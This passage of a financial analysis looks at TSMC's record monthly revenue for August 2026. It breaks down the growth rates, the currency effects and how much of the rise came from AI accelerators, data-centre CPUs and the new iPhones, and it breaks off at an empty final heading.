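# TSMC's record revenue for August 2026 and the demand for AI chips

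## TSMC and its monthly revenue reports

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract manufacturer of computer chips, and it makes most of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. It is based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, and its shares trade in Taipei and, as American depositary receipts (ADRs), in New York. Around the tenth of every month, the company publishes its revenue for the previous month. On 10 September, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of 514.81 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$) for August 2026, its highest for any month up to then. Investors and journalists follow these reports because they are among the earliest hard numbers on how much AI hardware the world is buying. Their usefulness for this purpose depends on when TSMC counts a sale, and is limited by how little the monthly report contains.

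### What a foundry does

TSMC has been a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies, since 1987. It sells no chips under its own name, so its customers need not worry about competing with their manufacturer. According to its annual report for 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year, and customers headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of its revenue.

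A few of those customers matter most for AI. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator. Accelerators are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Broadcom designs networking chips for data centres and helps large internet companies develop their own accelerators. Apple, for many years TSMC's largest customer, designs the processors in its phones and computers.

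TSMC publishes what some customers pay but does not name them. Its 2025 accounts identify them only as "client A" and "client B", as Taiwan News (2026) reported. Client A paid NT$726.9 billion, or 19% of TSMC's revenue, up from 12% in 2024. Client B paid about NT$645 billion, or about 17%. The press takes client A to be Nvidia and client B to be Apple, partly because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said that Nvidia was TSMC's biggest customer. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* also identifies the largest customer as Nvidia. The inference is well supported, but TSMC has not confirmed it. When a reporter for Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* asked TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, about the change in ranking, he answered, "We don't discuss that." There is no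 comparable figure for AMD or Broadcom.

TSMC's share of the foundry market depends on how the market is defined. The usual figure comes from the research firm TrendForce, whose *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% for the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of nearly US$40.2 billion. Samsung came second with 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC third with 5.4%, so TSMC's sales were about twelve times Samsung's. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC a similar 73% of what it calls the pure-foundry market. TrendForce's full-year estimates of TSMC's share, reported by Focus Taiwan, rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025.

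TSMC puts its 2025 share much lower, at 40%, because it uses a wider definition of the market. This definition, which it calls "Foundry 2.0", adds packaging, testing and the making of masks (the patterned templates for printing circuits). It also includes firms that manufacture their own designs, except memory makers. The market defined this way was worth US$305 billion in 2025, while TrendForce's 69.9% implies a market of roughly US$175 billion. The two percentages describe almost identical sales by TSMC, and neither is wrong. TrendForce's narrower definition is more relevant to the question of who makes AI accelerators.

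Customers come to TSMC mainly for its newest process nodes. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named by a number of nanometres (nm) that gets smaller with each new generation, from 7 to 5, 3 and now 2. The number was once a physical measurement, but Nordqvist (2026) points out in *TSMC's August revenue jumps 53.3% as chip sales accelerate* that it now identifies the generation rather than the size of every component on the chip. Newer nodes fit more computing into the same area and use less electricity per computation, and TSMC can charge more for them. Nodes of 7nm and below supplied 74% of the company's wafer revenue in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. TSMC began volume production at 2nm in the last quarter of 2025.

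### From an order to a line in the accounts

To see what a month's revenue measures, suppose that Nvidia wants more of an AI GPU whose design is already finished. It needs capacity in TSMC's factories, which customers sometimes pay for well in advance. TechSoda, a newsletter on the Taiwanese chip industry, found in TSMC's annual report for 2024 that customers had prepaid NT$291.1 billion to secure future capacity. The same report says that foundry customers "generally do not place purchase orders far in advance" for a particular product. Both can be true because a customer can reserve a quantity of capacity early and decide much later which chips to make with it.

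Once the order is in, TSMC starts processing the wafers. A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 12 inches across, on which the factory builds many copies of the chip at once by printing, etching and depositing one layer after another. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2025.

This stage takes months, and TSMC's accounts allow a rough estimate of how many. At the end of 2025, TSMC held inventories of NT$288.1 billion, according to its consolidated statements. Its cost of revenue for the year, meaning what it spent on making the goods it sold, was NT$1,527.8 billion, so the inventories equalled about 69 days of costs. A half-finished wafer has absorbed only part of its eventual cost, so if the inventories were all unfinished wafers and costs built up evenly, 69 days of costs would correspond to about 138 days of production. But inventories also include raw materials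 and finished chips awaiting shipment, which lowers the estimate, and the average covers old and simple products as well as the newest ones. The calculation therefore can't support an estimate much more precise than "a few months".

After the factory tests a GPU wafer and cuts it into chips, the chips for most AI accelerators still need advanced packaging, which joins several chips and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which TSMC describes as combining processor chips with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Other manufacturers supply the memory. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can delay a sale even when the wafers are ready.

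Under its accounting policy, TSMC recognises revenue when the customer obtains control of the goods, which is generally when they reach the place the customer has specified. Orders and wafer starts don't count as revenue, and prepayments count only once TSMC delivers what they were for. If one accelerator arrives on 31 August and an identical one arrives the next morning, their revenue falls in different months. When shipments are large and expensive, a difference of a few days at the end of a month can change the total even if the underlying business hasn't changed.

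The cash comes later still, since payment is normally due 30 days after the invoice date, or 15 days after the end of the month in which TSMC issues the invoice. TSMC records its price for the manufacturing as revenue, less an allowance for expected returns and rebates. Nvidia records the far higher price it charges for the finished product in its own accounts.

TSMC bills its customers mostly in US dollars but keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars, so the exchange rate affects every monthly revenue figure. In 2025, revenue grew by 35.9% in US dollars but only 31.6% in New Taiwan dollars, because a US dollar of sales converted to about NT$32.1 in 2024 but about NT$31.1 in 2025. TSMC's *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, lists a marked rise in the New Taiwan dollar against the US dollar as a risk to the business.

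These steps put months between a customer's decision and TSMC's revenue. Most of the accelerators that TSMC delivered in August 2026 probably began as wafers in the spring or early summer, in capacity that customers had reserved before that. If a cloud company had doubled its orders in August, almost none of the increase would have appeared in that month's revenue. A sudden drop in demand for AI chips would also take a while to show up in the monthly reports, because TSMC would still be delivering earlier orders.

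### Why the figure appears every month

TSMC publishes monthly revenue because Article 36 of Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act requires listed companies generally to do so. According to the *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013), an official summary of their filing duties, companies must enter the figure in the Market Observation Post System, a public disclosure website, "prior to the 10th day of the following month". In practice the tenth itself seems to be acceptable, since TSMC reported its August revenue on 10 September. It reported its December 2025 revenue on Friday, 9 January.

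According to the summary, banks, insurers and other financial companies have to report their operating expenses each month along with their revenue. Other companies have to report only consolidated operating revenue, which is the combined sales of the parent company and its subsidiaries, excluding sales to one another. As a manufacturer, TSMC therefore doesn't have to publish its costs each month, so readers can't calculate its profit from the monthly report.

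TSMC also publishes fuller quarterly and annual reports. Quarterly reports are due within 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters, after a review by outside accountants. Annual reports are due within three months of the end of the year, after a full audit, which is more thorough than a review. Nvidia and Apple, which report under American rules, publish their sales only once a quarter. TSMC's monthly figure gets so much attention largely because, for several weeks at a time, little else of comparable importance comes out of the AI supply chain.

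### What the report contains and leaves out

The August release is one paragraph long, followed by the names of the spokespeople. It gives revenue for August and for January to August, along with the percentage change in August revenue from July (month-on-month growth) and from August 2025 (year-on-year growth), and the percentage change in the eight-month total from the same period a year earlier. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026), a table on the company's website, lists revenue for each month of the year in millions of New Taiwan dollars, with a footnote that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

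TSMC's monthly revenue figures are unaudited and could later be corrected, but its record gives little reason to distrust them as a count of sales. On 9 January 2026, TSMC (2026) added December's revenue to that of the previous eleven months and reported NT$3,809.05 billion for 2025. The annual accounts that the board approved a month later have the same total. Likewise, the figures for April, May and June 2026 add up to NT$1,270.38 billion, exactly the revenue in the company's second-quarter results.

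The monthly release doesn't include profit or gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips), and revenue growth is a poor guide to either. In 2025, for example, TSMC's revenue rose by 31.6% and its net income by 46.4%. The release also omits the number of wafers shipped, their prices, and any breakdown by customer, product or process node. Nordqvist adds that nobody can use the monthly figures to reconstruct what an individual customer bought. Above all, the release has no figure for AI, so any statement that AI chips drove a particular month's revenue has to draw on other evidence.

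TSMC divides revenue in its regular accounts by how the chips are used, and the category closest to AI is high-performance computing (HPC). HPC accounted for 58% of revenue in 2025 and smartphones for 29%. HPC includes AI accelerators, but also the processors in ordinary servers and personal computers, networking chips, and chips for tablets, game consoles and mobile-phone base stations. HPC revenue is therefore an upper limit on TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators, and may be much higher than the actual figure. Many news stories nonetheless treat HPC as another word for AI.

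Readers usually compare a monthly report with two kinds of forecast, the company's guidance and the analysts' consensus. TSMC publishes its guidance once a quarter as a range in US dollars, along with the exchange rate it assumes. For July to September 2026, the range was US$44.6 billion to US$45.8 billion. Comparing a monthly figure in New Taiwan dollars with that range requires converting it and making an assumption about any months still to come. Consensus is the average of outside analysts' forecasts, compiled by a data firm such as LSEG. A result can fall within the company's guidance and still disappoint investors who relied on the analysts' forecasts.

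## The August figures and what the growth rates measure

TSMC reported revenue of NT$514.806 billion for August 2026, up 10.1% from July and 53.3% from August 2025. Revenue for January to August was NT$3,386.87 billion, up 39.3% from the same period in 2025.

Readers can check these percentages against totals that TSMC published earlier. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$467.58 billion for July. August revenue was NT$47.23 billion higher, an increase of 10.1%. TSMC (2025) reported NT$335.77 billion for August 2025, so revenue rose by NT$179.03 billion, or 53.3%, over twelve months. The same release lists NT$2,431.98 billion for January to August 2025. Revenue for those months in 2026 was NT$954.89 billion higher, an increase of 39.3%.

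The three growth rates are calculated correctly, but none is a clean measure of how fast TSMC's sales were growing. The monthly rate depends on the season and the timing of large shipments. The yearly rate depends as much on sales in August 2025 as on sales in August 2026, and also on the exchange rate, which changed a good deal between the two summers.

### The run of records

The table below compares each month of 2026 with the same month of 2025. The 2025 figures come from TSMC's *2025 Monthly Revenue* (2025). *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, gives the September and October figures.

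| Month | Revenue in 2026 (NT$ billion) | Change from the month before | Revenue in 2025 (NT$ billion) | Year-on-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 401.26 | +19.8% | 293.29 | 36.8% |
| February | 317.66 | −20.8% | 260.01 | 22.2% |
| March | 415.19 | +30.7% | 285.96 | 45.2% |
| April | 410.73 | −1.1% | 349.57 | 17.5% |
| May | 416.98 | +1.5% | 320.52 | 30.1% |
| June | 442.68 | +6.2% | 263.71 | 67.9% |
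| July | 467.58 | +5.6% | 323.17 | 44.7% |
| August | 514.81 | +10.1% | 335.77 | 53.3% |
| September | 511.86 | −0.6% | 330.98 | 54.6% |
| October | 586.89 | +14.7% | 367.47 | 59.7% |

Before 2026, TSMC's record monthly revenue was NT$367.47 billion, set in October 2025 (Han, 2025, *TSMC breaks one record after another*). January 2026 beat that record by 9%, and March beat January. May exceeded March by only 0.4%, and June, July and August each set another record. August was the first month above NT$500 billion.

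Seven of the first ten months of 2026 set a record, so a record month is not very informative. A company that grows evenly at 40% a year increases its revenue by about 2.8% every month, which makes every month a record. The size of the increase is more informative. Revenue rose by NT$47.2 billion in August, nearly twice the increase in June (NT$25.7 billion) or July (NT$24.9 billion).

A monthly rise as large as August 2026's 10.1% isn't rare for TSMC, whose revenue rose by more than that in five of the previous eighteen months. But four of those five rises followed a fall the month before, so they were at least partly recoveries. The clearest case is March 2026, when revenue rose by 30.7% after falling by 20.8% in February, which left it only 3.5% above January. August's rise followed three monthly rises in a row. It also wasn't due to a longer month, since July and August both have 31 days.

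September's revenue slipped by 0.6% to NT$511.857 billion, but the month has one day fewer than August, which is enough to account for the decline. Revenue per calendar day rose by 2.7%, from NT$16.6 billion to NT$17.1 billion. This adjustment is crude, because TSMC doesn't deliver the same amount every day, but it suggests that the slip is poor evidence of weakening demand. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record quarterly revenue, highest-ever September sales* (2026) used "highest-ever" in a narrower sense than the August headlines did, to mean the highest revenue for any September. September 2026 was the second-highest month overall.

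August's record lasted until October, when revenue reached NT$586.89 billion, 14% more than in August. In both 2025 and 2026, revenue rose in August, fell in September and rose again in October. The monthly changes were +3.9%, −1.4% and +11.0% in 2025, and +10.1%, −0.6% and +14.7% in 2026. Two years are too few to establish a seasonal pattern, although phone makers preparing for their autumn launches could well cause one.

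### Why yearly growth swung from 17.5% to 67.9%

Between April and June 2026, TSMC's year-over-year growth rate almost quadrupled, while its revenue rose by 7.8%. Most of the change in the growth rate was a base effect, meaning it came from the 2025 figures used for comparison.

Yearly growth goes up from one month to the next whenever revenue does better than it did between the same two months a year before. The exact relation uses growth factors, meaning one plus the growth rate (a factor of 1.301 is growth of 30.1%):

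this month's yearly factor = last month's yearly factor × (this year's monthly factor ÷ last year's monthly factor)

Revenue rose by 6.2% from May to June 2026, but had fallen by 17.7% from May to June 2025. The ratio of monthly revenue to revenue a year earlier therefore rose from 1.301 in May 2026 to 1.301 × (1.062 ÷ 0.823), or 1.679, in June, which is the reported growth of 67.9%. Most of that rise came from the 2025 drop. If revenue in June 2025 had been as high as in April 2025, the growth rate for June 2026 would have been 26.6%.

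A fairer comparison uses the 2025 quarterly average, which evens out unusual months. Monthly revenue averaged NT$311.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025. April 2026 was 32% above that average and June was 42% above it, so growth picked up by about ten percentage points during the quarter rather than fifty. TSMC (2026) reported growth of 36.0% for the whole quarter.

The reasons revenue was so high in April 2025 and so low in June 2025 are only partly clear. It fell by 24.6% between the two months, partly because the New Taiwan dollar was rising quickly. A US dollar converted to an average of NT$32.9 in the first quarter of 2025, about NT$31.1 in the second and NT$29.9 in the third. If April had the first-quarter rate and June the third-quarter rate, which is roughly the largest difference these averages allow, the exchange rate would have cut June's revenue by 9% relative to April's.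 Revenue in US dollars would still have fallen by about 17%.

TSMC's monthly table lists that fall but gives no reason for it. The quarterly totals suggest that it was due to timing, with an unusually large share of the quarter's deliveries arriving in April. In US dollars, revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was about 18% higher than in the first, and it rose another 10% in the third. A slump in demand in June would probably have been visible in those totals.

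August's 53.3% yearly growth does better on the same test, because it isn't measured against an unusually weak month. August 2025 was ordinary, with revenue 3.9% above July's, 1.4% above September's and slightly above the average for its quarter. Yearly growth rose from 44.7% in July 2026 to 53.3% in August because revenue grew by 10.1% between the two months, compared with 3.9% a year earlier: 1.447 × (1.101 ÷ 1.039) = 1.533.

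TSMC's revenue fell from August to September 2026, but yearly growth rose from 53.3% to 54.6% because revenue had fallen by slightly more in September 2025. Yearly growth could also rise at the end of 2026 without any increase in monthly revenue. Revenue was lower in November and December 2025 than in October 2025, so if it stayed at its October 2026 level, yearly growth would climb from 59.7% in October to 71% in November and 75% in December.

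Growth for the year to date is steadier because one unusual month has less effect on a longer total, but it can still jump. Adding June raised the rate from 30.0% for January to May 2026 to 35.6% for the half-year (TSMC, 2026). It then rose to 37.0% through July, 39.3% through August and, by 黃's figures, 43.3% through October. By the end of September, TSMC had earned more revenue than in all of 2025.

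### Separating currency from sales

Sales of US$1 million added about NT$29.9 million to TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and about NT$32.0 million a year later. The weaker Taiwan dollar alone would have increased reported revenue from those sales by 6.9%, with no change in sales volume or US dollar prices.

Those two rates come from the company's quarterly totals, which it publishes in both currencies. For July to September 2025, TSMC (2025) reported NT$989.92 billion and US$33.10 billion, or NT$29.91 to the US dollar, which matches the average rate in its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). For the same quarter of 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reported NT$1,494.24 billion and US$46.72 billion from the accounts of 15 October, or NT$31.98 to the dollar. The profit figures in *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (Times of Oman, 2026)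 imply the same rate.

Revenue for the quarter grew 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars and 41.2% in US dollars. The US dollar rate is the better measure of sales growth, though it still combines changes in quantity and price.

TSMC doesn't publish monthly revenue in US dollars, so August's growth in US dollars has to be estimated. At quarterly average exchange rates, revenue rose about 43%, from about US$11.2 billion in August 2025 to about US$16.1 billion in August 2026. At the 2025 exchange rate, August 2026 revenue would have been about NT$481 billion, so about NT$33 billion of the NT$179 billion increase comes from the change in the exchange rate.

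The estimate assumes that August's exchange rate equalled the average for its quarter, and other conversions give a somewhat higher result. *TSMC posts record monthly revenue for August on strong AI demand* (Chang and Kao, 2026) puts August revenue at US$16.32 billion. That implies about NT$31.5 to the US dollar, presumably the market rate around the day of the release. The same revenue converts to more US dollars when each one buys fewer New Taiwan dollars, and growth from a 2025 figure of US$11.2 billion becomes 45%.

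Neither rate is quite right for August. The spot rate is from a single day in September, after TSMC had made its August deliveries. The quarterly figure, a weighted average in TSMC's accounts, includes July and September. Each NT$0.10 on the 2026 rate changes the result by slightly less than half a percentage point, so the uncertainty is two or three points, far too little to bring the result back to 53.3%.

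August revenue was also a record in US dollars. At the quarterly average exchange rate, it was US$16.1 billion, compared with about US$14.6 billion in July. Currency probably contributed little to the 10.1% rise between the two months, since the average rate moved by only 1.2% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but TSMC does not publish the monthly rates needed to confirm this.

Currency matters much more to the claim that growth was speeding up. In US dollars, TSMC's August revenue grew by an estimated 45% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, while in New Taiwan dollars it grew by 33.8% and then 53.3%. The exchange rate had the opposite effect in 2025, making growth lower in New Taiwan dollars than in US dollars, because the New Taiwan dollar had strengthened since 2024. Third-quarter revenue that year grew by 30.3% in New Taiwan dollars and 40.8% in US dollars, and applying the same correction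 to August gives the 45% estimate. August revenue rose by about US$4.9 billion in 2026, compared with US$3.5 billion in 2025, but the percentage growth was similar because the business was larger.

Comparing August 2026 with August 2024 avoids most of the problem, since the US dollar was worth about NT$32.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and had nearly returned to that level by 2026. Over those two years, TSMC's August revenue slightly more than doubled in New Taiwan dollars, an average increase of 43% a year.

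The quarters of 2026 show a similar pattern. TSMC (2026) listed the average exchange rates for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, so growth in US dollars can be calculated. The exchange rate for the second quarter of 2025 can be calculated from the revenue and growth rates that TSMC reported a year later.

| Quarter of 2026 | NT$ per US$ a year earlier | NT$ per US$ in 2026 | Growth in NT$ | Growth in US$ |
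|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 32.9 | 31.6 | 35.1% | 40.6% |
| April–June | 31.1 | 31.6 | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| July–September | 29.9 | 32.0 | 50.9% | 41.2% |

In New Taiwan dollars, the growth rate held steady for two quarters and then rose fifteen percentage points. In US dollars, it dipped in the second quarter and then returned to its first-quarter level. Sales growth did speed up in the summer, but about half of the rise in New Taiwan dollars came from exchange-rate changes.

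The exchange rate lowered TSMC's reported growth early in the year and raised it later, so the two effects largely cancel in the total for January to August. Converting the figures quarter by quarter changes the reported growth of 39.3% to roughly 38%. The eight-month rate therefore needs the least currency correction of the three in the August release as a measure of year-on-year sales growth.

The exchange rate contributed less to October's growth than to August's. The New Taiwan dollar had weakened to an average of NT$31.0 to the US dollar by the last quarter of 2025, and according to 黃, TSMC assumed NT$31.8 for the last quarter of 2026. If that assumption holds for October, the month's 59.7% growth in New Taiwan dollars is about 56% in US dollars. October's growth rate would then be higher than August's by about six percentage points in New Taiwan dollars and about twelve in US dollars.

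## How much of the growth came from AI chips

Chang and Kao attributed the August record to "strong AI demand" in their headline, and the analysts they cited also pointed to orders for new smartphones. TSMC gave only totals and growth rates in its August release, so neither explanation can be checked against it. The company breaks down its revenue by type of use once a quarter, so the nearest evidence is the breakdown for July to September, which it published on 15 October.

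That split broadly supports the headline. Chips for data centres and computers supplied about four-fifths of the quarter-on-quarter growth and about nine-tenths of the year-on-year growth. The share from AI accelerators is much less certain because TSMC publishes very little about them.

### Revenue by type of use

TSMC's categories of use, which it calls "platforms", include HPC, smartphones, the Internet of Things (IoT, meaning small connected devices), cars, and digital consumer electronics such as televisions. In the table below, the second-quarter shares come from *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the third-quarter shares come from *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of the October call. The revenue columns are estimates made by multiplying each share by the quarter's total revenue.

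| Use | Share, April–June 2026 | Share, July–September 2026 | Revenue, April–June (NT$ billion) | Revenue, July–September (NT$ billion) | Growth reported by TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | 66% | 68% | 838 | 1,016 | +22% |
| Smartphones | 22% | 21% | 279 | 314 | +10% |
| IoT | 5% | 4% | 64 | 60 | +5% |
| Cars | 4% | 4% | 51 | 60 | +23% |
| Consumer electronics | 1% | 1% | 13 | 15 | −12% |
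| Remainder | 2% | 2% | 25 | 30 | n/a |

HPC's part of the increase in total revenue works out as follows:

- HPC revenue in the second quarter: 66% of NT$1,270.38 billion, or about NT$838 billion
- HPC revenue in the third quarter: 68% of NT$1,494.24 billion, or about NT$1,016 billion
- Increase in HPC revenue: about NT$178 billion
- Increase in total revenue: about NT$224 billion
- HPC's part of the increase: 178 ÷ 224, or roughly 79%

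TSMC rounds the shares to whole percentages, and the rounding errors matter more when one estimate is subtracted from another. In the table, IoT revenue falls from NT$64 billion to NT$60 billion, although TSMC reported that it grew by 5%. Based on the rounded shares alone, HPC could account for anywhere from 73% to 86% of the increase. TSMC also reported that HPC revenue grew by 22%, which on a base of NT$838 billion is NT$184 billion, or 82% of the total increase. Both estimates are consistent with HPC contributing about four-fifths of the increase.

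August's 53.3% growth was measured against August 2025, so the revenue split for the third quarter of 2025 matters more for that figure. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* gives HPC 57% of revenue in that quarter and smartphones 30%. Total revenue was NT$989.92 billion, so HPC revenue was about NT$564 billion. A year later, HPC revenue was 80% higher, an increase of NT$452 billion that made up about 90% of the growth in TSMC's total revenue.

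HPC's share of the growth is even larger in US dollars, because the weaker New Taiwan dollar raised the reported revenue of every platform, including those whose sales had barely grown. HPC revenue rose from about US$18.9 billion to US$31.8 billion, accounting for about 95% of the total US$13.6 billion increase. The rest of TSMC's business grew by only about 5%.

### From HPC to AI accelerators

HPC also includes other chips, such as the central processing units (CPUs) in PCs and servers, so its share of the growth is only a rough upper limit on the share from accelerators. Accelerators could account for all of HPC's growth only if sales of the other chips had stayed flat.

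TSMC last gave a full-year figure for accelerators in January 2026, when its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said they made up a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). HPC accounted for 58% of revenue that year, so accelerators made up about a third of HPC revenue.

This number is surprisingly low for a company whose growth most people attribute to AI, partly because TSMC defines AI accelerators narrowly. At its January 2025 earnings call, it defined them as AI GPUs, custom AI chips and controllers for high-bandwidth memory, when customers use them to train or run AI models in data centres. The definition excludes ordinary processors and networking chips, even those in the same rack as the accelerators.

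The definition also appears narrow when compared with the customer figures. Client A, presumably Nvidia, accounted for 19% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, about as much as TSMC attributed to accelerators from all customers combined. AMD and Broadcom also buy accelerators from TSMC, so if client A is Nvidia, a substantial part of its purchases must fall outside the definition. Those purchases probably include networking chips, processors and chips for gaming graphics cards.

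In January, TSMC also raised its growth forecast for accelerators. It expected revenue from them to grow by an average of close to "mid-to-high-fifties" percent a year from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply it nine- or tenfold. It forecast that total revenue would grow by close to 25% a year over the same period.

As a rough low estimate from these figures, accelerators supplied a quarter of TSMC's revenue growth. This assumes that they brought in about US$6.0 billion, or 18% of revenue, in the third quarter of 2025, and that their revenue then grew by 57% in a year, adding US$3.4 billion. If their revenue had doubled instead, they would have supplied 44% of the increase. Accelerator revenue would have had to more than triple to account for the whole rise in HPC revenue.

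A quarter is probably too low. The 57% is a five-year average, which is a weak guide to any single year, and the company had become more optimistic since January. When an analyst asked for an updated rate in July, Wei replied that it was "not a number, but it's stronger and stronger and stronger". TSMC's head of investor relations, relaying the analyst's question, also asked how the company defines an accelerator, but Wei didn't say. In October, the company said in its prepared remarks that demand for accelerators was strong, but again didn't give their share of revenue.

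Based on TSMC's figures, accelerators could therefore have supplied anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all of the year's growth. Both ends of that range look unlikely, because the low end would mean accelerators grew no faster than a forecast Wei has since called too low, and the high end would mean no growth in data-centre processors, which Wei has singled out as a growing business.

### AI agents and ordinary processors

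Wei's account of demand changed during 2026. In April, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he described a shift from AI that answers queries to AI agents that carry out commands. Agents use more tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so they need more computation. This could still be read as an argument about demand for accelerators.

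In July, he added that agents were leading to a "resurgence in the role of CPUs in AI data centers", on top of the demand for accelerators. A chatbot answering a question does most of its computation inside the model, which runs on accelerators. An agent given a programming task also runs code, searches files and operates other software, and most of those steps run on CPUs. The theory behind the new orders is that more agents will require more CPUs for each accelerator.

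TSMC stands to gain whichever company designs the processors. Wei said nearly all the designers are TSMC's customers, whether they use the x86 architecture common in servers and PCs or its competitors, Arm and RISC-V. In October, he said rising demand for CPUs and networking chips was adding to the underlying demand for accelerators. 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026), a summary of the October call, also reports that demand still far exceeded what TSMC could supply.

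These processors are hard to classify as either AI chips or other chips. Most people would count a CPU bought to run agents as part of the AI boom, but it isn't an accelerator under TSMC's 2025 definition. The same type of CPU might also go into a server that hosts a bank's website. TSMC may know roughly which customers want it for which purpose, but it doesn't publish a breakdown.

When another analyst asked in July how growth would divide between GPUs, other accelerators and CPUs, Wei said he couldn't give a specific number. He said all three use the same advanced manufacturing technologies, and TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers among them. Because supply is so short, using more wafers for CPUs leaves fewer for accelerators, so the mix of chips TSMC sells depends partly on how it allocates capacity, as well as on what customers want.

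HPC's growth is a better guide to AI's overall contribution than the accelerator figures. The parts of HPC least connected to AI, such as PC and console chips, were probably not growing much. Wei said in April that higher memory prices had softened the markets for PCs and smartphones, and in July that rising component prices were still hurting consumer products. If PC and console chips were flat or falling, most of HPC's growth must have come from data centres, where new spending is largely for AI. This is an inference from general remarks, since TSMC doesn't publish separate revenue for PCs or consoles.

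Some AI demand may also fall outside HPC. Wei said in July that power-management chips, which TSMC makes on much older process nodes, were in short supply because AI data centres need so many of them. If TSMC counts some of these chips under another platform, HPC's growth slightly understates the contribution of all AI-related chips, though it is still a rough upper limit for accelerators alone.

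Wei was speaking as a supplier explaining strong sales to investors, and some of his statements are too broad to help calculate AI's share of the growth. When an analyst asked whether cloud AI, AI on personal devices or more expensive equipment was behind the company's higher spending plans and demand, he answered, "It's all AI related, everything." TSMC's smartphone revenue for the quarter just ended was about NT$279 billion, so his answer can't describe the whole business and makes more sense as a description of what was growing.

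He was more careful about customers' forecasts. He said each customer tries to tell him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive and the forecasts add up to too much. TSMC therefore checks the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. By October, it was sending its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies at data centres in the United States, and according to 张's transcript, Wei called the feedback good. The checks matter for interpreting revenue because TSMC counts it when customers receive the chips, whether or not the chips are in use.

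### The new iPhones

Apple presented the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on 9 September, one day before TSMC published its August revenue. Both phones and the new iPhone Duo use the A20 Pro, a processor that TSMC makes on its 2nm process, according to TrendForce's *TSMC August Revenue Tops NT$500B for First Time* (2026). In October, *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026) attributed TSMC's record quarter mainly to AI orders and partly to the new iPhones.

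The timing fits, because Apple needs processors well before it can sell finished phones, so TSMC would have been delivering large numbers of them in August. TrendForce also mentions that customers were building up stocks for the new iPhones, but it appears to be describing the second quarter. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 4% in that quarter, so any early stock-building was too small to offset weakness elsewhere.

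The table below covers the two largest platforms over five quarters, using TSMC's reported shares and its quarter-over-quarter growth rates.

| Quarter | HPC share | HPC growth | Smartphone share | Smartphone growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 57% | 0% | 30% | +19% |
| October–December 2025 | 55% | +4% | 32% | +11% |
| January–March 2026 | 61% | +20% | 26% | −11% |
| April–June 2026 | 66% | +20% | 22% | −4% |
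| July–September 2026 | 68% | +22% | 21% | +10% |

Smartphone revenue rose in the second half of 2025, when phone makers were launching new models, and fell in the first half of 2026. It rose again in the third quarter, but by about half as much as a year earlier. One full cycle is weak evidence of a seasonal pattern, but the yearly iPhone launch is a good reason to expect one.

Smartphones contributed a much smaller share of TSMC's growth in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. In the 2025 quarter, smartphone revenue rose by about NT$47 billion, more than four-fifths of the company's total increase of NT$56 billion, while HPC revenue was flat. In the 2026 quarter, smartphone revenue rose by about NT$28 billion when calculated from the reported growth rate, or NT$34 billion when calculated from the rounded revenue shares. That was 12% to 15% of the total increase, which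 was four times as large as in the 2025 quarter.

Readers of the August report could have made a reasonable estimate of phones' contribution on 10 September, before the third-quarter figures came out in October. Smartphone revenue had averaged NT$93 billion a month in the second quarter, so a repeat of the previous year's 19% rise would have added about NT$18 billion a month. That is about a fifth of the NT$91 billion by which August's total revenue exceeded the second-quarter monthly average. Based on the actual third-quarter figures, phones' share was probably somewhat smaller.

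Smartphones accounted for only 3% of TSMC's revenue growth between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Smartphone revenue rose from about NT$297 billion to NT$314 billion, but in US dollars it was roughly unchanged at just under US$10 billion. The new iPhone processors largely replaced those Apple had bought for the previous year's models, so even a very successful launch adds less to yearly growth than the total sales of the new processors.

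Apple's contribution may still have been larger than these figures imply. The smartphone platform also includes chips for Qualcomm and MediaTek, which supply many makers of Android phones. Wei said in April that high-end phones were doing better while the wider market softened. If sales of chips for cheaper phones were falling, Apple's purchases could have grown by more than the platform as a whole. TSMC doesn't publish figures that separate Apple's purchases from the rest of the platform.

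### What this implies for August

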